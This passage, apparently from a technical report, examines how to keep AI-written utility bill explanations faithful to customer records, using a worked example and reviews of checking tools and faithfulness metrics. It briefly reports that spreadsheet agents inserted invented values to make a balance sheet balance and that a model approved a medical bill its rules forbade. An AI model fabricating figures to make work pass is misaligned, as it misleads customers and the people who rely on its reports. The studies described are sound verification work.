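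They also use a fine-tuned model, one with extra training on examples of the task, and fine-tuning can introduce errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes two fine-tuned financial models that inserted memorised phrases and figures regardless of the input. One wrote "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its outputs, while the original model never did. A model fine-tuned on old bills could similarly memorise a common fixed charge and repeat it after the charge has changed. The set rule blocks a memorised figure unless that figure is also in the customer's record.

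A companion paper, *A Unified Generative-AI Framework for Smart Energy Infrastructure* (Manjunath and Pruefer, 2026), has a slightly better test. Manjunath and Pruefer used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate statements for 50 records, again synthetic. All 50 statements passed the automatic check. Three annotators then rated 94% of them as fully accurate, 4% as having minor phrasing problems but no numerical errors, and 2% (one statement) as needing revision.

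Fifty passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate near 6%. If 6% of all statements would fail the check, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. The statement that needed revision is more informative, because people found a problem in it after it had passed the automatic check. Manjunath and Pruefer don't explain what the problem was. They also describe the restriction on numbers as an instruction in one place and as constrained decoding in another, so it isn't clear which of the two the result supports.

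### Citations and instructions

A citation identifies the evidence for a statement without limiting what the model can write. In *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, Shanivendra (2026) requires every paragraph of an answer about American tax documents to include a citation naming the document, pages and passage. If a citation is missing or malformed, the software has the model rewrite the answer, and after several failures it declines to answer.

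In a test with 55 questions, all the citations had the right format, but the cited text fully supported the claim only 94.5% of the time. The rate of unsupported claims was 1.8%. With so few questions, these percentages mean that about three answers lacked full support and about one contained an unsupported claim. The test also left out any question that needed a calculation, which would exclude much of what Ms Lopez asks.

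A citation can be accurate and still accompany a false statement. "You owe $91.98 (August invoice)" names the right source for the number, but it is false if the customer now owes a different amount. The citation is still better than a bare figure, because an attentive customer might notice the month. Citations can also be wrong. In two of FinVeriQA's answers, the model cited a passage for a sentence that the passage didn't contain, and the validator accepted the citations because it only checked that the passage existed.

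An instruction to use only the record is the easiest measure to add, and Mohammadi's experiment suggests that one sentence can remove most unsupported claims, but it gives no guarantee. Other parts of the system may also override the instruction. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models questions that the supplied material couldn't answer, such as the mood of replies to a post when no replies were visible. In free text, GPT-5.5 said that there was no reply data 98% of the time. When the output was a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented an answer 40 times out of 40. Four of six models still filled in the field when directly instructed not to infer sentiment.

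Billing systems often use such forms because other software can read them easily. If the form for explaining Ms Lopez's bill has a required field called `reason_for_higher_use`, a model may well enter "hot weather". Adding an option for "insufficient evidence" isn't a dependable fix, since all nine open-weight models in Usman's test ignored it. It is safer to leave out any field that the records can't fill, or to have code fill it.

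### Calculating before the model writes

Models used to be poor at arithmetic, and researchers were still building tests for it in 2025. In *FAITH*, for example, Zhang, Wang and Fu (2025) hid figures in the annual reports of large American companies and had models recover them from the tables.

Simple sums are now a much smaller problem. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested how well leading 2025 models add two numbers without tools. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, but Ms Lopez's totals have only five. Rajpurohit and colleagues found that GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, got 49 of 50 financial calculations right, including margins and percentage changes.

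Small models, which are cheaper to run on millions of messages, did worse. Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 calculations right. Ministral 3 8B, a newer model of about the same size, got 72 right. Every time it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, so a customer whose bill fell by $17.01 could read that it rose by that amount.

Larger models also make mistakes in longer calculations. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), the three best models answered about 90% of simple lookups in financial spreadsheets correctly, but just over 30% of complex calculations. Newer models are likely to do better. *CIFQA* (2026) compared three leading models with a system that passes calculations to ordinary code. On calculation-heavy questions, the system got 95.5% right and the models 83.7%, 70.3% and 45.1%. The models' main errors were choosing the wrong rate, mishandling dates such as leap years and quarter ends,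 and letting small rounding differences build up.

Most of these are mistakes in choosing which calculation to do, and a bill involves many such choices. A model could overlook a mid-month price change, or use different conventions on different days to split an increase.

Code that runs before the model can do all the calculations once, in the same way for every customer:

| Field | Calculation | Value |
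|---|---|---|
| `bill_change` | $108.99 − $91.98 | $17.01 |
| `bill_direction` | sign of the change | higher |
| `use_change` | 612 − 540 | 72 kWh |
| `effect_of_use` | 72 × $0.14 | $10.08 |
| `effect_of_price` | 612 × $0.01 | $6.12 |
| `effect_of_tax` | $5.19 − $4.38 | $0.81 |
| `home_amount_due` | $108.99 + $35.00 | $143.99 |
| `total_amount_due` | $143.99 + $64.30 | $208.29 |

The code should also check that the three effects add up to the change in the bill, and withhold the explanation if they don't. Three equal shares of $10.00 round to $3.33 each and add up to $9.99, so the code also needs a rule for which share gets the last cent.

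If this is left to the model, it may invent figures as well as get the sum wrong. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to build financial spreadsheets often typed in fixed numbers where formulas belonged, and sometimes inserted invented values to make a balance sheet balance. A model that has to split $17.01 into parts could similarly label whatever is left over as "other charges".

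SymGen also lets the model put a formula between the braces, such as `{{sep_total - aug_total}}`, which the software then calculates. On word problems with large numbers, this raised GPT-4's accuracy to 75%, from 64% when it reasoned in words. But the model still has to write the right formula. If it divides the increase by the wrong month's total, the software will calculate the wrong percentage. With a named field such as `bill_change_percent`, the model doesn't have to write a formula.

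Calculated fields also determine which causes a message can mention. The code can calculate how much each cause added, but not why Ms Lopez used more electricity. The model should receive a complete list of causes and an instruction to add no others. If a reply mentions only her higher use, software can then detect that a cause is missing, which is much easier than judging whether the word "because" is justified.

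It is better to calculate derived values before the message is drafted. If they are calculated afterwards, then to correct a wrong figure, software has to guess which calculation it was meant to show. With placeholders or restricted decoding, the model can't include a derived value unless it has already been calculated.

### Templates or generated prose

There is little evidence that customers find generated prose clearer. In the companion paper by Manjunath and Pruefer, a simulated study with 30 users found a statistically significant preference for generated statements over templates. The generated statements read at about a US eighth-grade level, which suits a bill. But simulated users are a poor substitute for customers, and people can prefer a text without it helping them understand what to pay.

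Generated text is easier to justify when the question is unusual. Suppose Ms Lopez writes, "I was away for half of September, so how can my bill be higher?" A template would explain the $17.01 but not address her absence. A generated reply can acknowledge that she was away, tell her that the meter still recorded 612 kWh, and suggest that she ask for a check of the reading.

The costs also fall differently. A template is expensive to write, approve and test, but nearly free to use. Generated text needs a model call and a check for every message. If a template costs *F* to prepare and generating and checking a message costs *c*, the template is cheaper once the company sends more than

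n = F / c

messages of that kind. With invented figures of $2,000 per template and four cents per message, that would be 50,000 messages. A large supplier might send that many September bill explanations in a day, but it may never receive 50,000 questions like the one about being away. Each change in the tariff or the rules can add to *F*, because someone has to revise and approve the wording again.

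A faulty template gives the same wrong sentence to everyone in the same situation, so testing one account of each kind should reveal the error. A model may explain 49 bills correctly and get the fiftieth wrong for no visible reason. Testing before launch can estimate how often this happens but can't find every case, so the company has to keep checking messages for as long as it sends them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues observe that careful templates can guarantee against hallucination, but they require much manual work and the text may sound robotic.

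A company doesn't have to use one design for a whole message. Amounts due, deadlines, overdue sums and the customer's rights are where an error does most harm, and they vary little in wording, so they suit fixed sentences that code selects. The explanation of the change can be generated text with placeholders. For Ms Lopez, that might give:

> Your September bill is $108.99, due on 21 October. An instalment of $35.00 on your payment plan has been overdue since 15 September. To bring your home account up to date, please pay $143.99. September's bill is $17.01 higher than August's. You used 72 kWh more, which added $10.08. The price also rose by one cent per kWh, which added $6.12, and the tax on these amounts added $0.81.

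Code produces the opening paragraph, and the model writes the second around calculated fields. If the model's paragraph fails a check, the company can send the opening alone or add a plain template built from the same fields, as FinVeriQA does when two drafts in a row fail. Even with the right field in the placeholder, the model could write "so $108.99 is all you owe us" and contradict the opening paragraph.

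## Checking each statement against the record by rule

A sentence such as "so $108.99 is all you owe us" contains the right figure from the right field, so only a check on the finished text can catch the error. A rule-based check uses ordinary code to compare each claim with the record. It gives the same result every time and takes almost no computing time. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a checker for explanations of credit-card recommendations that typically checks 14 claims in about nine millionths of a second.

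As with the auditing program for utility bills, the hard part is working out which field a sentence refers to.

### From draft to verdict

A full check has seven steps:

1. Extract the claims. "You owe $91.98 by 21 October" contains an amount and a date.
2. Normalise the values, so that "$108.99" and "108.99 dollars" become the same number and "21 October" and "Oct 21" the same date.
3. Link each claim to a field in the record.
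4. Compare the value, and then the binding: account, quantity, period, unit and total.
5. Recalculate any derived value.
6. Check that the message contains every required fact.
7. Accept the message, reject it or abstain.

A claim that the software fails to extract goes unchecked. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained a program to turn sentences about basketball into records with an entity, a value and a type, such as a player, 50 and "points". They then looked up each record in the game statistics. The program was over 90% accurate, but it found only about 60% of the facts it should have. A billing system should therefore hold back any message with a number or date it can't link to a field.

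The checker in *POLAR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents protect private data, normalises punctuation, spacing, capital letters, dates, amounts and identifiers before it looks for a match. Normalising dates requires a fixed order for day and month, because 5/10 means 5 October in Britain and 10 May in the United States.

Speech is even harder to check by rule. Meyer and colleagues had both code and a language model make the same 744 checks on simulated utility calls. In the disagreements they reviewed, the model was right seven times and the code eight. All the code's errors came from parsing speech, while the model missed evidence and gave inconsistent verdicts.

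The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, check numerical answers about company filings, and accept a stated value *v* if

|v̂ − v| ≤ τ

where *v̂* is the value their software calculates and *τ* is half a unit in the last place the filing reports. For a figure reported to the nearest million, *τ* is half a million. Bills are exact to the cent, so *τ* is half a cent and only the exact amount passes. A percentage with one decimal place has a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points, so "18.5% higher" would pass for Ms Lopez's increase of 18.49%.

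The checker also has to choose the formula itself. If the model wrongly divides the increase by September's total and reports that the bill rose by 15.6%, repeating its calculation gives 15.6% again. Hall and colleagues take the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer being checked.

The software should accept a message only if every claim passes and no required fact is missing. It should reject the message if the record contradicts a claim, and abstain if it doesn't have the evidence to decide. Both outcomes stop the message, but the distinction helps an engineer find the cause. A rejection usually means the draft is bad, while an abstention usually means a record is missing or the software couldn't interpret a sentence.

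### The faulty reply under four checks

The faulty reply told Ms Lopez that her bill was $17.01 higher "because you used more electricity", that she owed $91.98 by 21 October, and that she had nothing overdue. Suppose the checker has both invoices, the payment-plan ledger and the calculated fields. Each row of the table adds to the checks above it and shows what the checker then catches.

| Check | "because you used more electricity" | "You owe $91.98" | "You have nothing overdue" |
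|---|---|---|---|
| The number appears in the record | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The number matches the named field | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The calculation is repeated | Caught, if the causes must add up | Caught | Missed |
| The required facts are present | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The weakest check works like the rule that allows only numbers from the input, and it misses the same three errors.

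Matching the number to a named field catches a wrong amount only if the software picks the field before it looks at the value. The due date of 21 October belongs to September's invoice, so the software should link "You owe" to September's total, $108.99. Hall and colleagues work in this order in most cases. They choose the field from the concept, period and unit, then take the value from the filing regardless of the amount in the answer.

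Repeating the subtraction only confirms the $17.01. To catch the false cause, the checker also needs a rule that the causes named in a message must add up to the whole change. Higher use accounts for $10.08 of the change, which leaves $6.93 unexplained.

For the last check, suppose the company requires a reply to this question to include nine facts: September's use, the change in use, the change in the bill, the three causes of that change, September's total, the due date and the overdue instalment. The reply is missing the higher price, the extra tax, the $108.99 and the $35.00.

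This check catches "You have nothing overdue" only indirectly, because the reply omits the $35.00. It doesn't test whether the sentence is true. A revised reply could mention the $35.00 instalment, still end with "You have nothing overdue", and pass all four checks. To prevent this, the extractor has to turn the sentence into a claim with a value, such as `overdue_amount = 0`, and compare it with the ledger. Without the ledger, the checker would have no $35.00 to look for and should abstain.

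A rule can only catch the kind of error it was written for. *FinVerBench* (2026) includes a rule-based checker for financial statements that tests sums within a statement, links between statements and consistency from year to year. It necessarily finds every error that breaks one of these rules, but it can't tell a deliberately planted error from the ordinary noise in real data. A billing check could similarly mistake a harmless one-cent rounding difference for a wrong total.

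### Slot error rate

Checks like these grew out of research on dialogue systems, where a *slot* is one field that a sentence should express. In *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) generated sentences about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. They scored each candidate sentence by dividing the number of missing and redundant slots by the total number of slots, and used the scores to choose between candidates. Their software found slots by exact matching, so it couldn't handle yes-or-no facts, such as whether a hotel allows dogs. A billing statement such as "You have nothing overdue" is hard to check for the same reason.

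Later versions also count wrong values. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define the slot error rate as

SER = (added + missing + wrong values) / slots

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) also counts repeated values as errors. For the faulty reply, the slots are the nine required facts. Two are missing (the price and the tax) and two have wrong values (the total and the overdue amount), so the slot error rate is 4/9, or 44%.

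The rate weights every slot equally. A reply whose only error was "You have nothing overdue" would score 1/9, or 11%, and so would one whose only error was leaving out the 81 cents of extra tax. The rate is useful for comparing two systems, but whether to send a particular message should depend on which slot is wrong.

In this research, a checker's accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the text. Dušek and colleagues used a script that recognised slots by word patterns. They checked its results by hand and found two mistakes in 400 texts by the generators of the time, but it had misread 39 of 200 texts by people. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports a similar gap. Two pattern-based checkers were each 99.5% accurate on generated text but only 68.5% and 82.0% accurate on human text, which was much more varied.

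Current language models write more like people than like the generators of 2019, so patterns that a company tests on template letters could work badly on free prose. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes one response, a system for medical-device documents that compares dates, numbers and identifiers by pattern matching and uses a neural model for complex statements. Another response is to have the writing model declare what each sentence refers to.

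### VERITYGATE and declared claims

VERITYGATE, which Gupta published in October 2026, uses declarations. In his test, a conventional optimisation program chooses one to three credit cards for a household's spending, and a language model explains the choice. Along with the text of each claim, the model has to declare the claim's type, the evidence records it relies on, and the names and numbers it mentions. Ordinary code then puts the declaration through four gates:

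- **Evidence:** every cited record exists.
- **Entities:** every declared card or spending category is on the allowed list.
- **Numbers:** every declared number exactly matches a string on the allowed list.
- **Claim type:** the claim cites the right kind of record. A comparison of two cards, for example, must cite the record that names the best card for a spending category.

Gupta combined 50 spending profiles, three goals and three models into 450 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one explanation with the full evidence and one with only a short summary, making 900 test cases. He ran each case twice, once without repair and once with a single repair pass, in which the model received its errors and tried again. The results below are for explanations with the full evidence.

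| Model | Claims rejected before repair | Claims rejected after repair | Verified claims per explanation before repair | Verified claims per explanation after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

None of these models is the newest of its kind, but the bigger problem with reading 47.9% as an error rate is that a rejected claim may tell the customer nothing false. Before repair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared no disallowed number in any of its 150 explanations and cited a nonexistent record only once. Nearly all of its rejections came from the claim-type gate. For example, the model might correctly write that one card earns the most on dining but cite the record about annual fees, and the gate would reject the claim.

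Gupta examined 139 claim-type failures from a smaller run and found that the model had cited some evidence of the wrong type in 138 of them. The original prompt labelled each record with its type but never listed which type each claim needed, so some of the rejections reflect a rule that the models hadn't seen. The missing rule can't explain all of them, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had 841 claim-type failures, down from 985, after the repair prompt stated the relevant rules.

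The number gate is too strict in a different way, because it treats 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. Three people judged 25 claims, ten that had passed and fifteen that the evidence, entity or number gate had rejected. All three accepted four of the rejected claims, which had failed mainly because of this mismatch. Converting numbers to a standard form before comparing them would fix it. The raters agreed with each other 74% of the time on average, and their majority verdict matched the software's on only half of the claims.

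A more worrying disagreement was over a claim that the software passed but all three raters rejected. Its text mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the allowed list, but the model had declared no names or numbers, so the gates had nothing to check. VERITYGATE checks the declaration, not the text the customer reads, so a billing model could similarly write "because of the hot weather", declare nothing and pass. A company that uses declarations also needs code that scans the text itself for numbers, dates and phrases such as "because" and "nothing overdue", and holds the message if any are undeclared.

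Gupta also tested whether a language model could judge the explanations. GPT-4o compared 150 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text was an explanation written from the summary, and the other was the surviving claims from an explanation written with the full evidence. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, once in each order. It chose the first text in 83% of the 300 comparisons, and reversing the order changed its choice in 66% of the pairs. If Gupta had always put the same kind of text first, that kind could have appeared to win 83% of the time.

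When the judge was consistent, it usually preferred the explanation written without the evidence. The judge never saw the evidence, so its preference reflects how useful a text seemed, not whether it was faithful. The verified version was also a series of separate claims with some removed, so it may well have read less smoothly.

### Repair loops

VERITYGATE's repair pass reduced the share of rejected claims, but part of the reduction came from models writing less. For example, if four of a draft's eight claims pass before repair and three of five pass afterward, the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the reader gets one fewer verified claim.

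Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Judging from its figures, its explanations averaged about 13.7 claims before repair and 12.3 afterwards. Survival rose by 2.2 percentage points, but the number of verified claims fell by about half a claim per explanation. Llama lost more verified claims and had no clear gain in survival. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gain in survival, 8.3 points, but its gain of 0.14 verified claims was too small to distinguish from chance. A second pass with Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought no clear benefit.

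The procedure favors short answers because it keeps whichever version has fewer failing claims. It then deletes the claims that still fail and sends the rest. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no claims left.

Deleting a failed claim from a credit-card recommendation shortens the explanation, which may be acceptable. It is riskier in a bill, because the message may lose its only mention of the overdue instalment. The software should therefore check the required facts again after every repair. If the second draft fails, using a template or passing the question to an employee makes more sense than continuing to try.

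Repair can work better when the error message is specific and code does the calculation. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Canadian bank BMO that checks mortgage documents against business rules. For a rule involving arithmetic, the language model writes only the formula, and a calculator runs it. A second model checks that the formula fits the rule. If it doesn't, the first model tries again, up to twice, with the wrong formula included in its prompt.

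The test used about 1,000 scanned documents and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. On the hardest arithmetic rules, 7% of the answers failed to match the expert's answer exactly, compared with 56% without the arithmetic step. The experiment removed the calculator, the second model and the retries together, so it doesn't show how much the retries contributed. The arithmetic step made almost no difference on rules that needed several steps of logic, where the failure rate was 28% with it and 29% without it.

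For Ms Lopez, most of the formulas should already exist as calculated fields. A loop like LAVA's would help only with a calculation nobody had anticipated, such as the cost of her weekend use.

### FinVerify and audit assertions

Auditors have long checked whether a financial statement is right by testing separate *assertions*, such as occurrence (the transaction really happened), completeness (nothing is missing), accuracy, cut-off (it is in the right period) and classification (it is under the right heading). *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) applied the same idea to AI agents that answer questions about company finances. Its framework has five sets of checks, called protocols.

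| Protocol | What it checks | A sentence to Ms Lopez that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | The source was available on the date in question | "On 1 September you had already paid August's bill" (she paid on 12 September) |
| Source fidelity | The evidence contains the numbers | "A $5.00 late fee applies" |
| Comparability | The numbers share a period, unit and basis | "Your price rose by $14.86 per kWh" (15 cents minus $0.14) |
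| Accounting integrity | The calculation is right | "Your bill rose by $17.10" |
| Financial-model fidelity | The formula and definition are right | "Your bill rose by 15.6%" |

Completeness isn't one of the five, though in one of its tests FinVerify also rejects answers that omit a required claim. A billing checker would need to test every message for completeness.

In FinVerify, a language model first extracts the numbers from the answer and the evidence, with a word-for-word quote for each. Code discards any quote that doesn't appear in the evidence, and fixed rules decide which protocols apply. FinVerify accepts an answer only if every applicable protocol passes, rejects it if it can prove a violation, and otherwise abstains. The model can still assign the wrong period or unit to a genuine quote, and Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

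When an authoritative formula exists, software tests whether three kinds of statement can all be true at once:

(every x_i = its stored value) and (v̂ = f(x)) and (|v̂ − v| ≤ τ)

Suppose a reply tells Ms Lopez that she owes $108.99 in total. The stored values are $108.99, $35.00 and $64.30, which *f* adds to give a *v̂* of $208.29. The stated *v* is $108.99, so the three conditions can't all hold and the software rejects the reply.

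In a very similar real case, an answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million. It had correctly added four figures from the filing, so it would have passed a check of its arithmetic alone, and it passed the other applicable checks too. But the company's own formula includes a fifth item, $4,804 million of inventory, which brings the correct total to $13,750 million.

FinVerify's tolerance would be too loose for a bill. It allows a difference of one ten-thousandth of the amount, which is about two cents on $208.29. It also accepts a value that is 100 times too large or too small, so that 0.15 can match 15%. On a bill, this would let "$15 per kWh" pass when the record shows $0.15, unless a separate check on units caught it.

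Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge on five benchmarks. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, accuracy is the share of accept and reject decisions that were correct, and coverage is the share of answers that received a decision. Each cell gives FinVerify's result first, then the judge's.

| Benchmark | Answers | Precision | Accuracy | Coverage |
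|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 | 76.7% / 56.4% | 70.3% / 62.9% | 81.2% / 99.7% |
| FinQA | 600 | 89.0% / 85.2% | 81.6% / 37.7% | 86.2% / 96.0% |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 92.1% / 93.1% | 90.0% / 40.7% | 93.5% / 99.2% |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 | 87.9% / 69.7% | 80.0% / 52.2% | 74.6% / 100% |
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 99.8% / 98.4% | 97.0% / 58.0% | 99.3% / 99.5% |

The XBRLFiling results are the most relevant to billing. The questions concern figures that companies file in a machine-readable format, with a label, period and unit for each value, much like the fields in a billing database. On these questions, FinVerify rejected 94 of the 96 wrong numerical answers, accepted one and abstained on one. It also rejected 17 correct answers. Hall and colleagues' earlier system, VeriFin, works similarly and accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of 18 tests.

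FinVerify did much worse on FinQA and TAT-QA, which provide only a passage and a table. On TAT-QA, it accepted 43 of the 54 wrong numerical answers and rejected four. Accepting every numerical answer would have been slightly more accurate than FinVerify on both benchmarks, at 83.9% on FinQA and 90.9% on TAT-QA. FinVerify's advantage seems to come mainly from having authoritative data to compare answers with, which a company normally has for its own bills.

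The comparison with the judge is somewhat unfair. On three of the benchmarks, FinVerify had access to filings or tables that the judge didn't, and the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now old model. The judge's low accuracy came largely from rejecting correct answers, including 247 on XBRLFiling.

FinVerify also accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers on Agent Finance Reasoning, which contains longer analyses. A company would have to send most of the others to an employee or rewrite them. However, FinVerify accepted only 21 wrong answers, while the judge accepted 120.

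### Source fidelity and binding

Guan and colleagues designed their protocols after sorting 190 wrong answers from the Agent Finance Reasoning benchmark. They put 145 (76.3%) under source fidelity, 32 under financial-model fidelity, eight under comparability, three under temporal integrity and two under accounting integrity. They then used the same benchmark as one of their five tests, so FinVerify's result on it may be too favorable.

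This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that most failing claims had the right value but the wrong binding. If three-quarters of errors are failures to follow the source, agents might seem to be inventing or miscopying numbers.

The two studies divide errors differently. Source fidelity covers missing, wrong and unsupported evidence, so it includes a real number from the wrong table. In one case, an agent had to explain how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. It used a table of total income before tax instead of the one for continuing operations, and reported that foreign income fell by 8.9% when it actually rose by 65.6%. Under the five protocols, this is a source fidelity error because the evidence was wrong. Zhu and colleagues would call it a binding error because the agent attached figures for one quantity to another.

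The studies also differ in what they counted. Guan and colleagues gave each wrong answer one label, for its earliest cause, while Zhu and colleagues scored every numerical claim in a report. A language model assigned each of Guan and colleagues' 190 labels in a single call, with no human check, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, both studies suggest that arithmetic is a small part of the problem. Only two of the 190 errors were in accounting integrity, so a checker that only repeated calculations would have caught very few.

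### Refusing to decide without evidence

Some claims depend on free text that code can't interpret, such as an employee's note from a call. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in doctors' bills. Its "contract" is a set of fixed rules for what code decides, what a model decides, and what happens when evidence is missing.

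Code finds the fee catalogue that was valid on the date of treatment. It then checks that each billing code exists, that the quantity is within the limit, and that no two codes exclude each other. The language model judges only whether the doctor's documentation supports each item. It can answer that the documentation supports the item, contradicts it or lacks necessary information. For the first two answers, it must also supply a word-for-word quote, which code checks against the documentation. Without a valid quote, the contract discards the verdict and records that the basis for a decision is incomplete.

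Code also derives the outcome for the whole bill from the separate findings. When one model was asked to check a whole bill by itself, it noted that no rule existed for a billing code but still approved the bill, even though the contract did not allow approval when a rule was missing. Deriving the outcome in code prevented this inconsistency.

Hölter and colleagues tested four open models on 36 invented cases and compared the contract with a single prompt that left every decision to the model. The contract produced the right outcome more often with two models and less often with the other two. Across all four models, it was right in 111 of 144 cases, compared with 118 for the single prompt. It wrongly approved 6 bills, compared with 16 for the single prompt, but 14 of those 16 came from one model.

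Across two versions of the contract, the requirement for quotes overturned 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been right. In one case, the documentation stated explicitly that the doctor had not done an examination listed on the bill. The model correctly found a contradiction but gave no quote, so the contract left the bill undecided instead of rejecting it. The quote check is also shallow, because it tests only whether the quoted text occurs in the documentation, and even a single matching letter is enough to pass.

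The cases are few and artificial, and each model ran only once, so the study doesn't establish how such a contract would perform in practice. A utility could probably apply a similar rule to its most serious claims because the evidence is usually a field, which code can attach without relying on a model to quote it. For "You have nothing overdue", the evidence would be the logged result of the payment-plan query. If the query failed, the software would withhold the sentence, even though it would be true for most customers. For Ms Lopez, the query would have returned $35.00, so the software would have rejected the reply.

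## Scoring faithfulness with trained detectors and language-model judges

Rule-based checks depend on linking each sentence to a field, which is hard for some sentences. "Your usage crept up a little, and that's what pushed the bill higher" contains no number, date or field name, but it misstates the cause, as the faulty reply to Ms Lopez did. Companies can use a second model to check wording like this and to score large batches of messages when comparing systems.

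The second model may be a small classifier trained only for this job or a general language model given instructions. In both cases, the score depends heavily on definitions.

### Supported claims divided by all claims

FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a text into short factual claims and reports the share that a source supports. Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, does the same with the retrieved material as the source. In *ragR* (2026), which brings this kind of scoring to the programming language R, a claim scores 1 if the retrieved material supports it and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a message is

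faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The faulty reply to Ms Lopez contains seven claims. Given the invoices and the payment-plan ledger, a judge should find support for four of them, or 57%. Given only the invoices, it could easily find support for five, or 71%. A strict judge would still reject "You have nothing overdue" as unsupported, but many judges would probably accept it.

Removing evidence can therefore raise the score. To catch a missing record, the judge needs everything the company holds on the account, not just what the writing model received.

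Like the slot error rate, the fraction gives every claim the same weight, so a false "You have nothing overdue" lowers it by the same amount as writing 613 kWh instead of 612. Padding also raises the fraction. Adding three true statements, such as her account number and the price per kWh in each month, would raise the faulty reply's score from 57% to 70% without correcting anything.

Many messages can contain errors even when the average score across claims is high. If 95% of claims are right and errors are independent, about three in ten messages with seven claims contain at least one error (1 − 0.95⁷). *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a detector for RAG systems, fails the whole answer if one claim is bad, and this stricter rule is a better basis than an average for deciding whether to send a message.

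### One reply, several scores

Judges often follow a rubric, a written set of labels and rules for applying them. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, published the one they used to test language models on financial documents. The judge splits an answer into claims of up to 120 characters and labels each one supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, which means "unclear or partially supported". The score is

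faithfulness = (supported + ambiguous) / all claims

The rubric counts ambiguous claims as faithful, which matters for a bill. The explanation "Because you used more electricity" is partially supported, since higher use accounts for $10.08 of the $17.01 increase. A judge could reasonably call it ambiguous, and the rubric would then count it as faithful.

| What the judge receives | Only supported claims count | Ambiguous claims count too |
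|---|---|---|
| Invoices and payment-plan ledger | 4 of 7 (57%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Invoices only, with "nothing overdue" accepted | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

The same three errors can therefore score anywhere from 57% to 86%.

Similarly, Caillaut and colleagues' six models scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on this rubric but between 0.67 and 0.81 on Ragas. The difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts also differed. Even within Ragas, changing the judge model moved one system's score from 0.67 to 0.78.

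Counting only contradictions makes a bigger difference. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, another toolkit, which treats a claim as faithful unless the supplied material contradicts it. Answers written from retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. If a billing query failed and returned a blank record, this metric would give an invented bill a nearly perfect score.

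None of these versions penalises omission, so a letter that correctly gave only the September total and its due date would score 100% on all of them. Caillaut and colleagues measure completeness separately, by comparing the answer with a reference answer:

completeness = correct / (correct + incorrect + missing)

For a bill, a list of required facts can replace the reference answer. If the letter must give the September total, the due date and any overdue instalment, and gets two of these three facts right, its completeness is 2/3, or 67%. The faulty reply gets five of its nine required facts right, so its completeness is 5/9, or 56%.

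### Entailment models and span detectors

An entailment model estimates how likely a source is to support a claim, contradict it or do neither. HHEM, a detector from the RAG software company Vectara, is similar but gives a whole answer one score for consistency with its source. Yu and colleagues counted answers scoring below 0.5, Vectara's recommended threshold, as inconsistent. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes MiniCheck, which checks separate claims against a document.

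Such models need little compute, but they don't do arithmetic. Checking "Your bill went up by 18.5%" against Ms Lopez's two totals takes a subtraction and a division, so a model that compares meanings has little basis for judging the claim.

Other detectors mark the faulty words. LettuceDetect learned to do this from RAGTruth, a public collection of answers by six language models in which people marked the unsupported passages. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) explains that the official score compares the marked characters. Precision is the share of the detector's marked characters that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's marked characters that the detector found. F1 combines them:

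F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks the six characters "$91.98" in the faulty reply, and a detector marks the fourteen characters "You owe $91.98". Recall is 100%, precision is 6/14, or 43%, and F1 is 60%, even though the detector found the right error. Scores can be even lower for a binding error, such as "In August you used 612 kWh", where an annotator may mark "August" and the detector "612". Both marks identify the same error, but their overlap is zero.

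Highlighted words help an employee review a draft, but this kind of detector can't highlight an omission, such as a missing instalment, because there are no words to mark.

### Detectors in customer service, 2024

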